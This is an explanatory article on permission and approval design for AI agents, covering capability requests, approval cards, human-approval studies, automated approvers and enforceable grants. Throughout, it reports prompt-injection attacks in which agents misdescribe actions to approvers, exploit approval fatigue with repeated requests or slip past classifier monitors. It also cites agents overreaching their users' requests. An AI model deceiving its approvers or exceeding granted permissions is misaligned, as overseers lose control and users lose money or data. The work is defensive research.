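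In ToolFence, a refused call can become a pending proposal. The proposal changes nothing until a reviewer approves it, and the agent then has to make the call again. Removing this option lowered task completion under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% that agents achieved with no defence. But the reviewer in these tests was another language model. On a benchmark of long attacks that spread their instructions over many records, 29.4% succeeded against ToolFence, compared with 76.3% without a defence, with Qwen3-max as the agent. Approval helps only if the reviewer can recognise a bad request, and Li, Cao and Xiao say that planted records can make a harmful action look like a necessary step, so the reviewer may approve permissions that are too broad.

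### Existing formats

An internet standard for structured requests already exists. Many websites use OAuth, a protocol that lets an application act on someone's account at another service without learning their password. The application traditionally asks for a "scope", a short string such as "read profile". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) added a field called `authorization_details` for requests that a short string can't express, such as permission to pay 45 euros to Merchant A.

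Each object in this field must have a `type`, which determines what else it may contain. The standard offers five common fields, for locations, actions, kinds of data, a specific resource and levels of privilege. It has none for an amount or a number of uses, so the designers of each type add their own. In Lodderstedt and colleagues' payment example, the object contains the amount, the currency and the creditor's name and account. The server adds the user's identity later, when it issues the access token, a credential that the application presents to the payment service.

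An object with several values in several fields is a request for every combination of them. If an application lists "read" and "write" as actions and "contacts" and "photos" as data in one object, it is requesting permission to change the contacts as well as the photos. To request only reading contacts and writing photos, it has to send two objects, much as Maria's refunds need two entries.

The server must reject a request that has an unknown type, an unknown field or a missing required field. Otherwise, it could ignore a restriction it doesn't understand. For example, if it skipped an unfamiliar `max_uses` field, it could issue a token with no limit on uses.

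The user may approve less than the application requested. The server can also fill in details that the request left open. For example, an application might ask to read account balances and let the user choose which accounts. The user chooses them during the approval and the server adds their numbers to the result, so the addition doesn't go beyond what the user agreed to.

The standard has no general method for deciding whether one request is narrower than another. "Write" may include "read" in one service but not in another, so each type needs its own rules. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft that is not yet a standard, proposes a way for applications to look up how a type works. It also defines an error for insufficiently detailed requests, with structured guidance on how to correct them.

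The Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to the programs people use to control them, is looser. In version 1, every permission request concerns a tool call. A July 2026 proposal for version 2, by the developer benbrandt, would require only the session's identifier, a title, and the list of choices to show the user. An optional `subject` could contain structured information about a tool call or a command. For a command, it would have to include the command and the full path of the folder in which it would run.

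The proposal keeps the wording of the prompt separate from the subject. Version 1 gives agents a reason to put the wording in fields that also describe the tool call, which can change how the call appears elsewhere. The subject is optional, so the protocol can handle approvals that have no structured target. But a request titled "Allow refund?" with no subject would also be valid, and Maria would learn no more from it than from the old prompt. A program that doesn't recognise a subject may show a generic prompt or refuse, depending on its policy, a choice the OAuth standard doesn't allow. The proposal also has no common fields for the principal, limits or lifetime, so a program that needed a scoped grant would have to get them from somewhere else.

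Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, already makes structured requests for files and network access. In the mode OpenAI recommends for most tasks, it can edit files in the current workspace but asks before using the internet or going outside the workspace. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a request to run a command can include the command, the folder it runs in and a reason. An experimental field lists the additional file or network access the command needs. For network requests, the user sees the destination host and protocol, and approval for one port doesn't cover other ports on the same host.

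Codex can also ask for more permissions while it works. *Add request permissions tool* (Mousseau, 2026), a change note, describes how Codex sends the requested permissions to the program the user is working in, which returns those the user approved, and then resumes. This is close to a capability request, since the user can approve less than Codex requested. But OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a permission profile as a combination of rules for files and network destinations. Such rules can allow Codex to reach the shop's payment service, but they can't distinguish an $80 refund from an $8,000 one.

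### Commands and services that are hard to describe

The main objection to structured requests is that some actions, especially shell commands, don't fit into fields. CapScope handles part of this problem by splitting a compound command into segments and checking each one against a list of permitted beginnings. Permission for `pytest`, a program that runs tests, therefore also covers `pytest tests/` but not `pytest && rm notes.txt`, which would delete a file afterwards. It also rejects commands that insert the output of another command, because the text alone doesn't show what will run.

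Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that CapScope leaves some gaps. Like `npm test`, `pytest` runs code from the project, which can do anything the operating system allows. CapScope removes redirections before the check, so a permitted command might still write its output to a file. Search programs such as `grep` can read files outside the folders the agent has permission to read. Better analysis would close some of these gaps, but it can't determine everything an arbitrary program will do.

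A sandbox removes the need to understand a command, because the operating system restricts which files and network addresses the program can reach. The slides from UT Austin describe such a sandbox for Claude Code. It is off by default, but when enabled it also confines every program that a shell command starts. The request can then describe the access a command needs instead of predicting its effects. For example, software can enforce "may write inside this folder and may not use the network" even for an unfamiliar script. This description is still rough, since a script allowed to write to a folder may also be able to erase everything in it.

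A sandbox on Maria's computer can't control what happens inside the payment company's systems. For outside services, Wei and Xiong propose effect contracts, which are signed lists of every effect a call could have, including effects on third parties. As in *Agenra*, the effect can depend on the arguments, so the contract for a message to Bob would list only a disclosure to Bob. If the service can't certify that detail, the contract covers the whole operation, which for email might mean a disclosure to anyone. A grant for writing to Alice doesn't cover that, so the enforcement point refuses even a message to Alice.

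This default is safe, but it could make many services unusable with narrow grants. It also relies on a complete contract. If a payment service starts sharing customers' details with an advertiser and its contract omits this, the check will pass and nobody will notice. Wei and Xiong tie each contract to one version of a service, so a contract for version 3 can't authorise a call to version 4. They acknowledge that when a service's workings are hidden, people will have to assemble its contract from documentation and observed behaviour, without proof that the contract is right.

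If neither a sandbox nor a contract can describe an action well enough, the request can contain the exact command and limit it to one run. The agent then can't change or repeat the command, but the approver has to work out what it will do.

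## Human sign-off: what people are shown and how they decide

A capability request gives an agent no authority until someone approves it, so the design still depends on a person reading a screen. If human sign-off is the only control, nothing else limits the agent after that person approves the request.

### One call, a whole plan or a standing rule

With per-call sign-off, the harness pauses before each consequential tool call. The agent has filled in every argument by then, so Maria can judge the order number and amount if the prompt shows them. But she has to be available throughout the task and pay attention to each prompt. Wang and colleagues say that a single request to restructure a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts in Claude Code, one for each file edit, command and outside call. Each prompt also shows only one step, and some steps are harmful only because of earlier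 steps.

With per-plan sign-off, the agent describes the whole task before starting, and Maria approves, edits or rejects the description. She makes one decision instead of many and can catch a bad approach before the agent acts on it. But agents often write plans before they know the facts. For example, the plan "Find the orders with broken lamps, then refund them" contains no order numbers. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports an experiment in which people could add, delete and split the steps of an assistant's plan. The assistant then turned each main step into an action with parameters, so the researchers had to ask participants to include all the necessary details in the plan.

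Approving a plan doesn't make the agent follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a design in which a planning model hands its plan to an executor, and nothing forces the executor to keep to it. Software could check the agent's calls against the plan only if the plan were precise enough, and a plan that precise would be much like a capability request.

A standing rule allows or forbids a whole class of actions in advance, such as "allow refunds under $50" or "never delete anything". It can spare Maria many prompts, but she has to predict which cases will come up. A rule with a target, limits and a lifetime is close to a scoped grant. "Always allow" permissions are much looser, and Wang and colleagues observe that they only accumulate, since each click widens what the agent may do and nothing narrows it again. Some products instead have the model itself interpret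 a file of rules written in ordinary language, which Wang and colleagues consider no better than a promise from the agent to behave.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers combine setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Reviewing afterwards suits code because a developer can usually restore an earlier version, but it is less useful for a refund that has already reached someone's card.

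### What a person can add

Maria may know that the customer for order 4417 rang this morning and asked for a new lamp instead of a refund. If nobody has recorded that, no rule can take it into account. Wang and colleagues argue that many permission decisions depend on such missing information, which even a perfect model couldn't work out from the user's request. They cite an experiment in which letting agents ask questions raised task success by up to 74% compared with agents that couldn't ask. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) points out that people also bring preferences and expertise, and can change their minds about what they want halfway through a task.

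Developers seem to use this knowledge mainly to correct misunderstandings. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% chose risky or destructive commands, which a rule can recognise more easily.

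Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, looked more closely at how software practitioners answer permission requests. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Many of the answers concern facts that a capability request would state:

- 81.3% were more willing to grant a permission if its scope was clearly bounded;
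- 67.3% were less willing if the request didn't fit the task;
- 69.2% were less willing if it would delete files, and 23.4% would never allow that;
- 98.1% were more willing if the agent would only read.

Whether they could undo the action also mattered. One interviewee was wary of deletions and relied on backups to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state which actions can be reversed. They also suggest letting people indicate whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. If Maria refuses a refund on order 4471 because the number is wrong, the agent should correct the number. If she refuses because the customer should get a replacement, the agent should stop trying to refund the order.

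People can exercise this judgement only if they read the request. In the same survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. People probably overstate how carefully they read, so the true share of careful readers may be lower.

### Drawing the prompt from the request

Even a careful reader can approve the wrong action if the agent writes the approval prompt. An agent misled by a hostile email might describe an ordinary refund while submitting a different payment. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill built a gateway called Agent Step-Up to test a remedy (*Approve What, Exactly?*, 2026). The agent sends its tool call to the gateway, which uses the call to generate an approval card. The card appears on the user's phone, and the agent can't edit it.

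A card for Maria's request, with a separate entry for each order, might look like this:

```
REFUND TO CARD: orders 4417 and 4418

Order 4417    up to $80, once    to card ending 0312
Order 4418    up to $40, once    to card ending 7745
Total         up to $120
On behalf of  Maria (support team)
Used by       agent session 7f3a
Valid for     60 minutes after approval

Agent's explanation (UNTRUSTED, may be false):
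"Both lamps arrived broken."
```

In Agent Step-Up, the card's title lists every recipient, account, web address and file path in the call, so an agent can't hide an extra recipient in a less visible field. The gateway replaces invisible characters with visible codes and adds a warning. It shortens very long values and adds a button to show the rest. Names the agent chose for its arguments go in a separate part of the card, so a reader won't mistake them for the gateway's own labels. The agent's explanation starts collapsed under a label marking it as untrusted.

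Approval prompts for different requests also have to look different. Kodathala and colleagues tested an MCP feature that lets a server show the user a form. The form contained only text the server supplied. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical forms, and both went through after the user's side accepted. The MCP specification directs sensitive requests to a different mode, but a developer could easily overlook that. Agent Step-Up writes out each value with its type, and an automated test checks that two different calls never produce the same card.

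Banks face a similar problem, and European payment rules from 2018 require the payer to see the amount and the payee while approving a remote payment. Those two facts are not enough for an agent that can also send email. In one simulation, attacks succeeded 20% of the time when the approval card showed only the payee and amount, and 6% of the time when it showed the whole call. The shorter card left out details such as an email's text or an additional recipient.

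Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software kits for running agents and found that those with structured arguments generally left the display to the developer. Only OpenClaw came with a card that made invisible characters visible and limited the length of the text.

### Testing the card on models

Kodathala and colleagues measured how much the card helps when the agent lies. They used 609 pairs of ordinary user tasks and malicious instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark. The agent claimed to be carrying out the user's task while it submitted the attacker's action, and a simulated approver compared what it saw with the task. When the agent wrote the approval prompt, 54% of the attacks succeeded. With the trusted card, 3% succeeded, all through actions that the gateway's policy allowed without approval.

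That approver checks every detail and never gets tired, so 0.03 is a best case. Kodathala and colleagues also simulated an approver who believes the agent's explanation whenever it is visible. For that approver, the attack success rate was 0.54 with or without the trusted card. Removing the explanation from the card lowered the rate to 0.05. An "untrusted" label may therefore not be enough for someone who reads only the explanation.

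They then gave the same kind of decision to 15 language models from nine companies. Each model judged 23 misleading requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them. The models caught 30% of the misleading requests from the agent's own description and 98% from the trusted card. Every model did better with the card, and the weakest caught 90% with it. Hiding the agent's explanation made almost no difference for the models.

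The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, compared with none when they saw only the description. Much of this came from the test materials, because many of the requests contained placeholder text instead of a real message. Of the 103 refusals, 88 mentioned the placeholder text, and without those the rate would have been about 2%. A real card could cause a similar problem, though, because showing more details gives an approver more reasons to object.

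Kodathala and colleagues didn't test any people. They used simulated approvers, whose miss rates they assumed, and a language model that read 34 short test cases without a deadline or a backlog of other prompts. The experiments show that the card contains the evidence needed to catch most of these attacks, but they can't show how often Maria would notice it.

Using a separate phone had no measurable benefit. A trusted card on the agent's own computer gave the same results as the phone in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. But none of the simulated attackers took control of the computer's display, which is the attack a separate phone would help to stop.

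### Testing the display on people

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) showed people different displays in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Their central example is an agent that reconciles supplier invoices and sends only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, so the reader can see the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

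The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four displays. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The first display showed only a short description. The second added the exact arguments. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones into a statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

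| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, but the benefit of organising it is less certain. The adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence statement than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The statement did not help with unsafe requests that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, as people approved 7 of 30 with each display.

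Even with the best display, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and on average half the requests they saw were unsafe. A real approver might see hundreds of harmless prompts between dangerous ones. The better displays also took about twice as long to read as the short description. That may be worth the extra time for a payment, but a developer who gets dozens of prompts an hour is unlikely to spend half a minute on each.

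A capability request would show Maria the target and the amount, much like the display with exact arguments. She would not learn from it that an attachment contains data she meant to keep private unless the software also tracked where the data came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this, and it raised a correct alert for 107 of 120 unsafe steps in a scripted test. Some consequence statements would therefore be missing or incomplete in practice. They warn that a confident but wrong summary could make people less careful, and they have not yet tested how people respond to one.

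### Approval fatigue

People who repeatedly see the same kind of prompt tend to stop reading it, an effect known as approval fatigue. Researchers documented it long before AI agents. Hossain and colleagues summarise studies from 2010 to 2013 in which few phone users paid attention to new apps' permission screens, and people accepted consent dialogs that resembled familiar boilerplate. The design of a browser warning strongly affected whether people heeded it.

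Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably safe, so these high rates don't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. These two rates don't measure the same thing, because people may reject a plan to get a better one rather than because it is dangerous. Still, people seem to engage more with a plan than with the next command in a long series.

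Anthropic also ran an experiment to see what people would miss. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a general coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

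The testers were not risking their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace these prompts with an automated check. But the gap would have to be much smaller for per-call approval to look like a strong defence.

Fatigue also leads people to turn the prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule to allow some shell commands. Many of these rules covered an entire programming language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

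Attackers can exploit fatigue by making an agent send many requests until the user approves one. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on the number of pending requests in any of the seven agent kits where they could measure it. Agent Step-Up allows one pending card per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. In simulations with an imperfect approver, these limits reduced the attacks' success rate from 1.00 to between 0.45 and 0.60, which is still very high. Kodathala and colleagues also simulated an approver whose attention declines with each prompt. Asking only about amounts and new payees let through slightly fewer attacks than asking about everything (0.31 against 0.35), but the order changed under different assumptions about fatigue.

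### Careful people who approve carelessly

Many developers who carefully review their agents' code still often approve agent actions without close review. Wu and colleagues asked their 203 developers how often they did this for seven types of action, including reading secrets, running destructive commands and using the internet. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one type. The figure was 61% among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

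A command that uploads a password leaves no trace in the finished code, where a developer may reasonably expect to catch mistakes. Developers who inspected the exact changes to files approved several dangerous types of action less often, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review.

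Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who rely heavily on agents may both hear about more problems and face more approval prompts, so the gap doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

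These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and removed 380, mostly because respondents had finished too quickly or failed other quality checks. People who admit to approving actions without reading them are probably telling the truth, though, so if anything the 61% may be too low.

Two experiments suggest that effort alone won't solve the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the output but often didn't produce the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident whether or not they found the defects. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. Technical experts did worse than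 others on some tasks because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and were easy to verify.

### An experiment with standing rules

If people tire of prompts, it seems sensible to let them decide once, in advance, while they are still paying attention. Yan tested this with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 were overreaches, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading unrelated private messages.

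The participants used one of three kinds of control:

- **Per-action approval:** 34 people allowed or refused every action.
- **Automated review:** for 44 people, a language model had already allowed eight of the actions, and they decided on the other ten.
- **Standing rules:** 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They then decided only on the actions that their rules sent back to them.

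Everyone saw the same plain description of an action whenever a prompt appeared, including any amount or recipient.

| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when overreach caused a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

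Standing rules reduced the number of prompts but also blocked less overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time saved over per-action approval was not statistically significant.

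The rules were weak mainly because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Under the "ask" rules, participants were prompted about 199 overreaching actions and approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, bringing the total that went ahead to 148.

In the automated review group, the model sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants, so each one went ahead because a person approved it.

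It isn't clear why people with standing rules approved more. Selection could be part of the explanation, since people who chose "never" for private information didn't get those prompts, which left more permissive people to answer them. But selection can't explain why a lower share of overreach was blocked overall, because that figure includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Participants might have felt that setting the rules had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons. Participants also sometimes approved actions they had earlier opposed. In 56 cases, a participant received a prompt for an overreaching action that they had said, before the simulation, the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24.

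Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar when the analysis included only the original participants. The day was also simulated, and nobody could lose money. People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, which suggests that asking users how safe they feel is a poor way to evaluate a permission system.

The experiment's rules had categories but no target, amount or expiry, so it doesn't test capability requests. Someone who chose "ask" because they didn't want to allow or forbid all spending might readily allow an $80 refund on order 4417 within the next hour. Yan acknowledges that the broad categories may explain why so many people chose "ask". More specific rules might lead to firmer decisions but would take longer to set up, and nobody has yet compared the two kinds of rules.

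### Automated approvers

Another response to fatigue is to let a language model answer the approval prompts. Wang and colleagues reviewed systems up to April 2026 and found that none in production relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. They took this as evidence that human participation was indispensable. Then, in August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, its automated approver, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans.

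Auto mode first applies fixed rules, which let the agent search files and edit code inside the project without further review. A separate language model, the classifier, examines riskier actions such as shell commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary or the contents of the pages and files the agent has read. Anthropic removed the commentary so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removed the contents to keep hostile text away from it. This fits Agent Step-Up's finding that models judged much better from the call than from the agent's description.

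In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This second comparison is weaker because people who choose different modes may also give their agents different work, and because a model graded the harm.

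The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but points out that it would have missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about hidden instructions from attackers than about accidents. In an outside test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against Claude models with auto mode. But the attackers had designed them for an older Claude model, and an attacker who could study the current system might do better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

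Automated approval also reduces what users can see and control. Michael and Roesner found that the commercial agents they tried tended either to ask for approval very often or to use an automated reviewer with little transparency. A person who doesn't know why the reviewer allowed an action can't easily correct the decision.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The classifier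 has to infer the extent of the user's consent from a conversation, whereas a scoped grant states it in fields that ordinary code can check.

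## How an approval becomes a grant that software enforces

After Maria approves the request, the system has to record her approval in a form that a program can compare with every later call. If it stores only "approved: yes", the record doesn't specify the two orders on the card, and the same approval could be used to refund a different order.

### From request to execution

The whole path fits in a short program:

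```
when the agent submits a request:
    r = canonicalise(request)        # refuse unknown fields
    d = digest(r)
    decision = policy(r)             # allow, refuse or ask
    if decision is "refuse": log it and stop
    if decision is "ask":
        show the approver a card drawn from r
        if there is no valid approval of d: log it and stop
    save the decision with d         # if saving fails, stop
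    issue grant g from r

when the agent makes a call:
    c = canonicalise(call)
    in one indivisible step:
        if g does not cover c now: log it and refuse
        mark one use of g as spent
    log the attempt, run c, log the result
```

Besides looking up order numbers and finding where file paths lead, canonicalising can involve reformatting values. Agent Step-Up, the approval-card gateway from Kodathala and colleagues, puts email addresses in lower case and stores a shell command as a list of separate arguments. It also refuses calls with arguments that the tool's description doesn't list, and it allows only one amount per call, because a check that added up several amounts could let a negative one cancel out a large payment.

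The software then computes a digest of the canonical request with a hash function, which turns text of any length into a number of fixed length. Agent Step-Up uses SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit digest. The same text always gives the same digest, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest. The digest can therefore be used to identify the exact request Maria approved.

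A hash function gives different outputs for 80 and 80.0, even though they are the same amount, so every program involved has to write the request identically. Kodathala and colleagues tried five sample decimal numbers in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and found that three would hash differently in a verifier written in another programming language. This error is safe because the verifier would refuse a legitimate call rather than accept a false one. The shop could avoid it by writing amounts as whole cents.

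Next, a policy determines whether the request is allowed, refused or sent to a person. Agent Step-Up's policy, for example, can require a person's approval for first-time recipients, amounts above a threshold and destructive actions. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification adds a fourth outcome, a warning. It also calls for the host to fail closed, refusing the request if the policy or the evidence for a decision can't be processed.

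If the policy requires approval, Agent Step-Up stores the canonical call and gives the agent only an identifier for the pending approval. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, the agent can do other work until a message arrives with the decision.

Maria's phone responds by signing the digest, the identifier and a nonce, a random value that the system uses only once. Only her phone has the private key that makes this signature, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A typed "yes" in a chat is much weaker evidence. Kodathala and colleagues cite a red-team study in which an agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, not from the owner.

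The system should save an approval before acting on it. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record from a content-management project, describes a bug in which the program logged a warning and carried on when it failed to save an approval. A destructive tool call could therefore run with no record of who had approved it.

When the agent returns with the identifier, Agent Step-Up runs the call it stored. If the agent resends the arguments and their digest differs from the original, the gateway refuses the call. *Agent-First Tool API* also saves the complete call, including the records it refers to, and resumes from that copy.

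The log needs an entry before the call as well as after it. Suppose the program crashes just after sending the $80 refund, before the payment service replies. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime (the software in which agents run) that saves the intended action before contacting an outside service. After such a crash, it marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't repeat the call automatically, because the customer may already have the money. An internet standards draft, *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), defines an approval record that other organisations can verify without relying on the agent's operator.

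### Spending an approval once

The program checks and records each call in one indivisible step to prevent duplicate refunds. If these were separate steps and the agent sent the same call twice within a millisecond, the software could check both calls before recording either, and both would pass.

To stop a second use of a grant, the software has to change the grant's state from "issued" to "consumed" in the same step that causes the effect. A nonce isn't enough because it only distinguishes one grant from another, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Intent to Execution Grant*. They built a small prototype for financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, they sent it 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant, and exactly one succeeded. The prototype kept its grants in the memory of one program, so the result doesn't show that this would hold across several servers.

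The software also needs a rule for failed calls. In *Agenra*, a failed call still uses up its permit, so the agent needs a new approval to try again. This can annoy the approver when a service is unreliable, but a call that times out may still have moved money, and an extra prompt usually does less harm than an extra refund.

### Three calls against one grant

For a call *c*, a grant *g* and a time *t*, the check is a conjunction, which is true only if every part is true:

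covers(*g*, *c*, *t*) =
holder(*c*) = holder(*g*)
∧ principal(*c*) = principal(*g*)
∧ effects(*c*) ⊆ effects(*g*)
∧ target(*c*) ∈ targets(*g*)
∧ within(*c*, limits(*g*))
∧ valid(*g*, *t*)

The symbol ∧ means "and". As with the request, the harness supplies the holder and the principal.

Suppose Maria has approved one card refund of up to $80 on order 4417, for use by session 7f3a within an hour. The table shows what would happen to three calls made 20 minutes later if the grant were still unused.

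| Condition | $80 on order 4417, session 7f3a | $40 on order 4419, session 7f3a | $80 on order 4417, session 91c2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Principal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Target | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Validity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Run | Refuse | Refuse |

The software doesn't assess whether the customer for order 4419 deserves a refund, though they may well. The entry for order 4418 also has a different target, so it wouldn't help. The agent can submit a new request.

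The software refuses session 91c2's request, even though it matches the refund Maria approved exactly, because the session could belong to another agent that found the grant's identifier in a shared log. That agent may have read a hostile email that Maria's agent never saw. If it used the grant, Maria's own agent could no longer use it.

The holder check works only if a session must prove that it is 7f3a. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) requires the caller to prove that it has a particular private key. For each request, the receiving system sends a random challenge that expires after 30 seconds. The caller signs the challenge together with the request's method, its path and a hash of its contents. A thief who copies the grant but not the key can't produce the signature. The harness, not the model, should hold the key.

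### One exact action or a class of calls

For an exact action, the software can compare digests. If Maria approved a refund of $80, a refund of $79 has a different digest and the software refuses it. Comparing digests can't show that 79 is less than 80, so a grant for "up to $80" has to keep its fields in readable form and use the full conjunction. The software still uses the digest to protect the text of the grant, but it checks the fields to determine which calls the grant covers.

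Agent Step-Up supports both. By default, one approval covers one exact call. If the user ticks "allow similar", the gateway builds a grant from the approved call and includes the grant's digest in what the phone signs. Later calls under the grant may change only the amount, up to a cap, and free text, up to a length limit. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses stay fixed, and the grant works for one tool in one session.

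Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that tried to use one approval for a different recipient. When the gateway offered no grants, the agent had to ask again, and a simulated approver who sometimes missed a changed recipient let the attack through 20% of the time. With a grant, the gateway refused the new recipient and the rate fell to zero. But when the approver approved 30% of cards without reading them, grants raised the attack's success rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval of a grant also approves its later uses.

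Exact approval therefore suits a large payment to a new supplier, where a second prompt is a minor burden. Approving a class of calls suits routine work that would otherwise tire the approver with dozens of prompts. The basic form of Wu, Zhang and colleagues' scheme covers only one exact action and leaves sets of permitted actions to a later extension. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) limits each approval to one execution and voids it if the target, the value or the relevant state changes beforehand.

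### Signed tokens and handles

The system can put a grant's fields in a signed token and give the token to the agent's harness. The payment service then verifies the signature and reads the limits without contacting the token's issuer. Alternatively, the system can keep the fields on a server and give the harness a handle, a random identifier that the service has to look up.

*FirecREST v2* (2025) describes this choice in a working system that gives programs access to supercomputers. Its developers check signatures locally because asking the issuer each time adds a network request and a delay. As a result, they can't withdraw a token after issuing it, and a token may still list a user's old role after that role has changed. They reduce both problems by making tokens expire very quickly.

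*NEBULA* (2026), a specification for long-lived login credentials, uses opaque identifiers because a self-contained token can't be revoked immediately. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) discusses having a service check with a central server whether a token is still valid, but this requires the lookup that a self-contained token otherwise avoids.

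A token for a payment also can't enforce a one-use limit, even if it states one, because every copy contains the same text and the same valid signature. When Agent Step-Up issues tokens instead of running calls itself, the receiving service has to keep a record of the token identifiers it has accepted. So Maria's single-use refund requires a record on some server whether the shop chooses a handle or a token. A handle is simpler if the shop runs the enforcement point, but a token makes more sense if the payment company runs it and won't accept the shop's word alone.

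In the July 2026 revision of MCP, a server can rely on the client to carry its state. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's announcement, a server that needs confirmation returns a question and an opaque string, and later gets the string back with the answer. In the announcement's example, the question is "Delete 3 files?" and the string is encoded but unsigned text that lists files a, b and c. A real server needs to protect the string because it passes through software that the server doesn't control. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, reports that the specification requires protection against tampering when the string affects authorisation, but only recommends tying the string to the principal, the original request and an expiry time.

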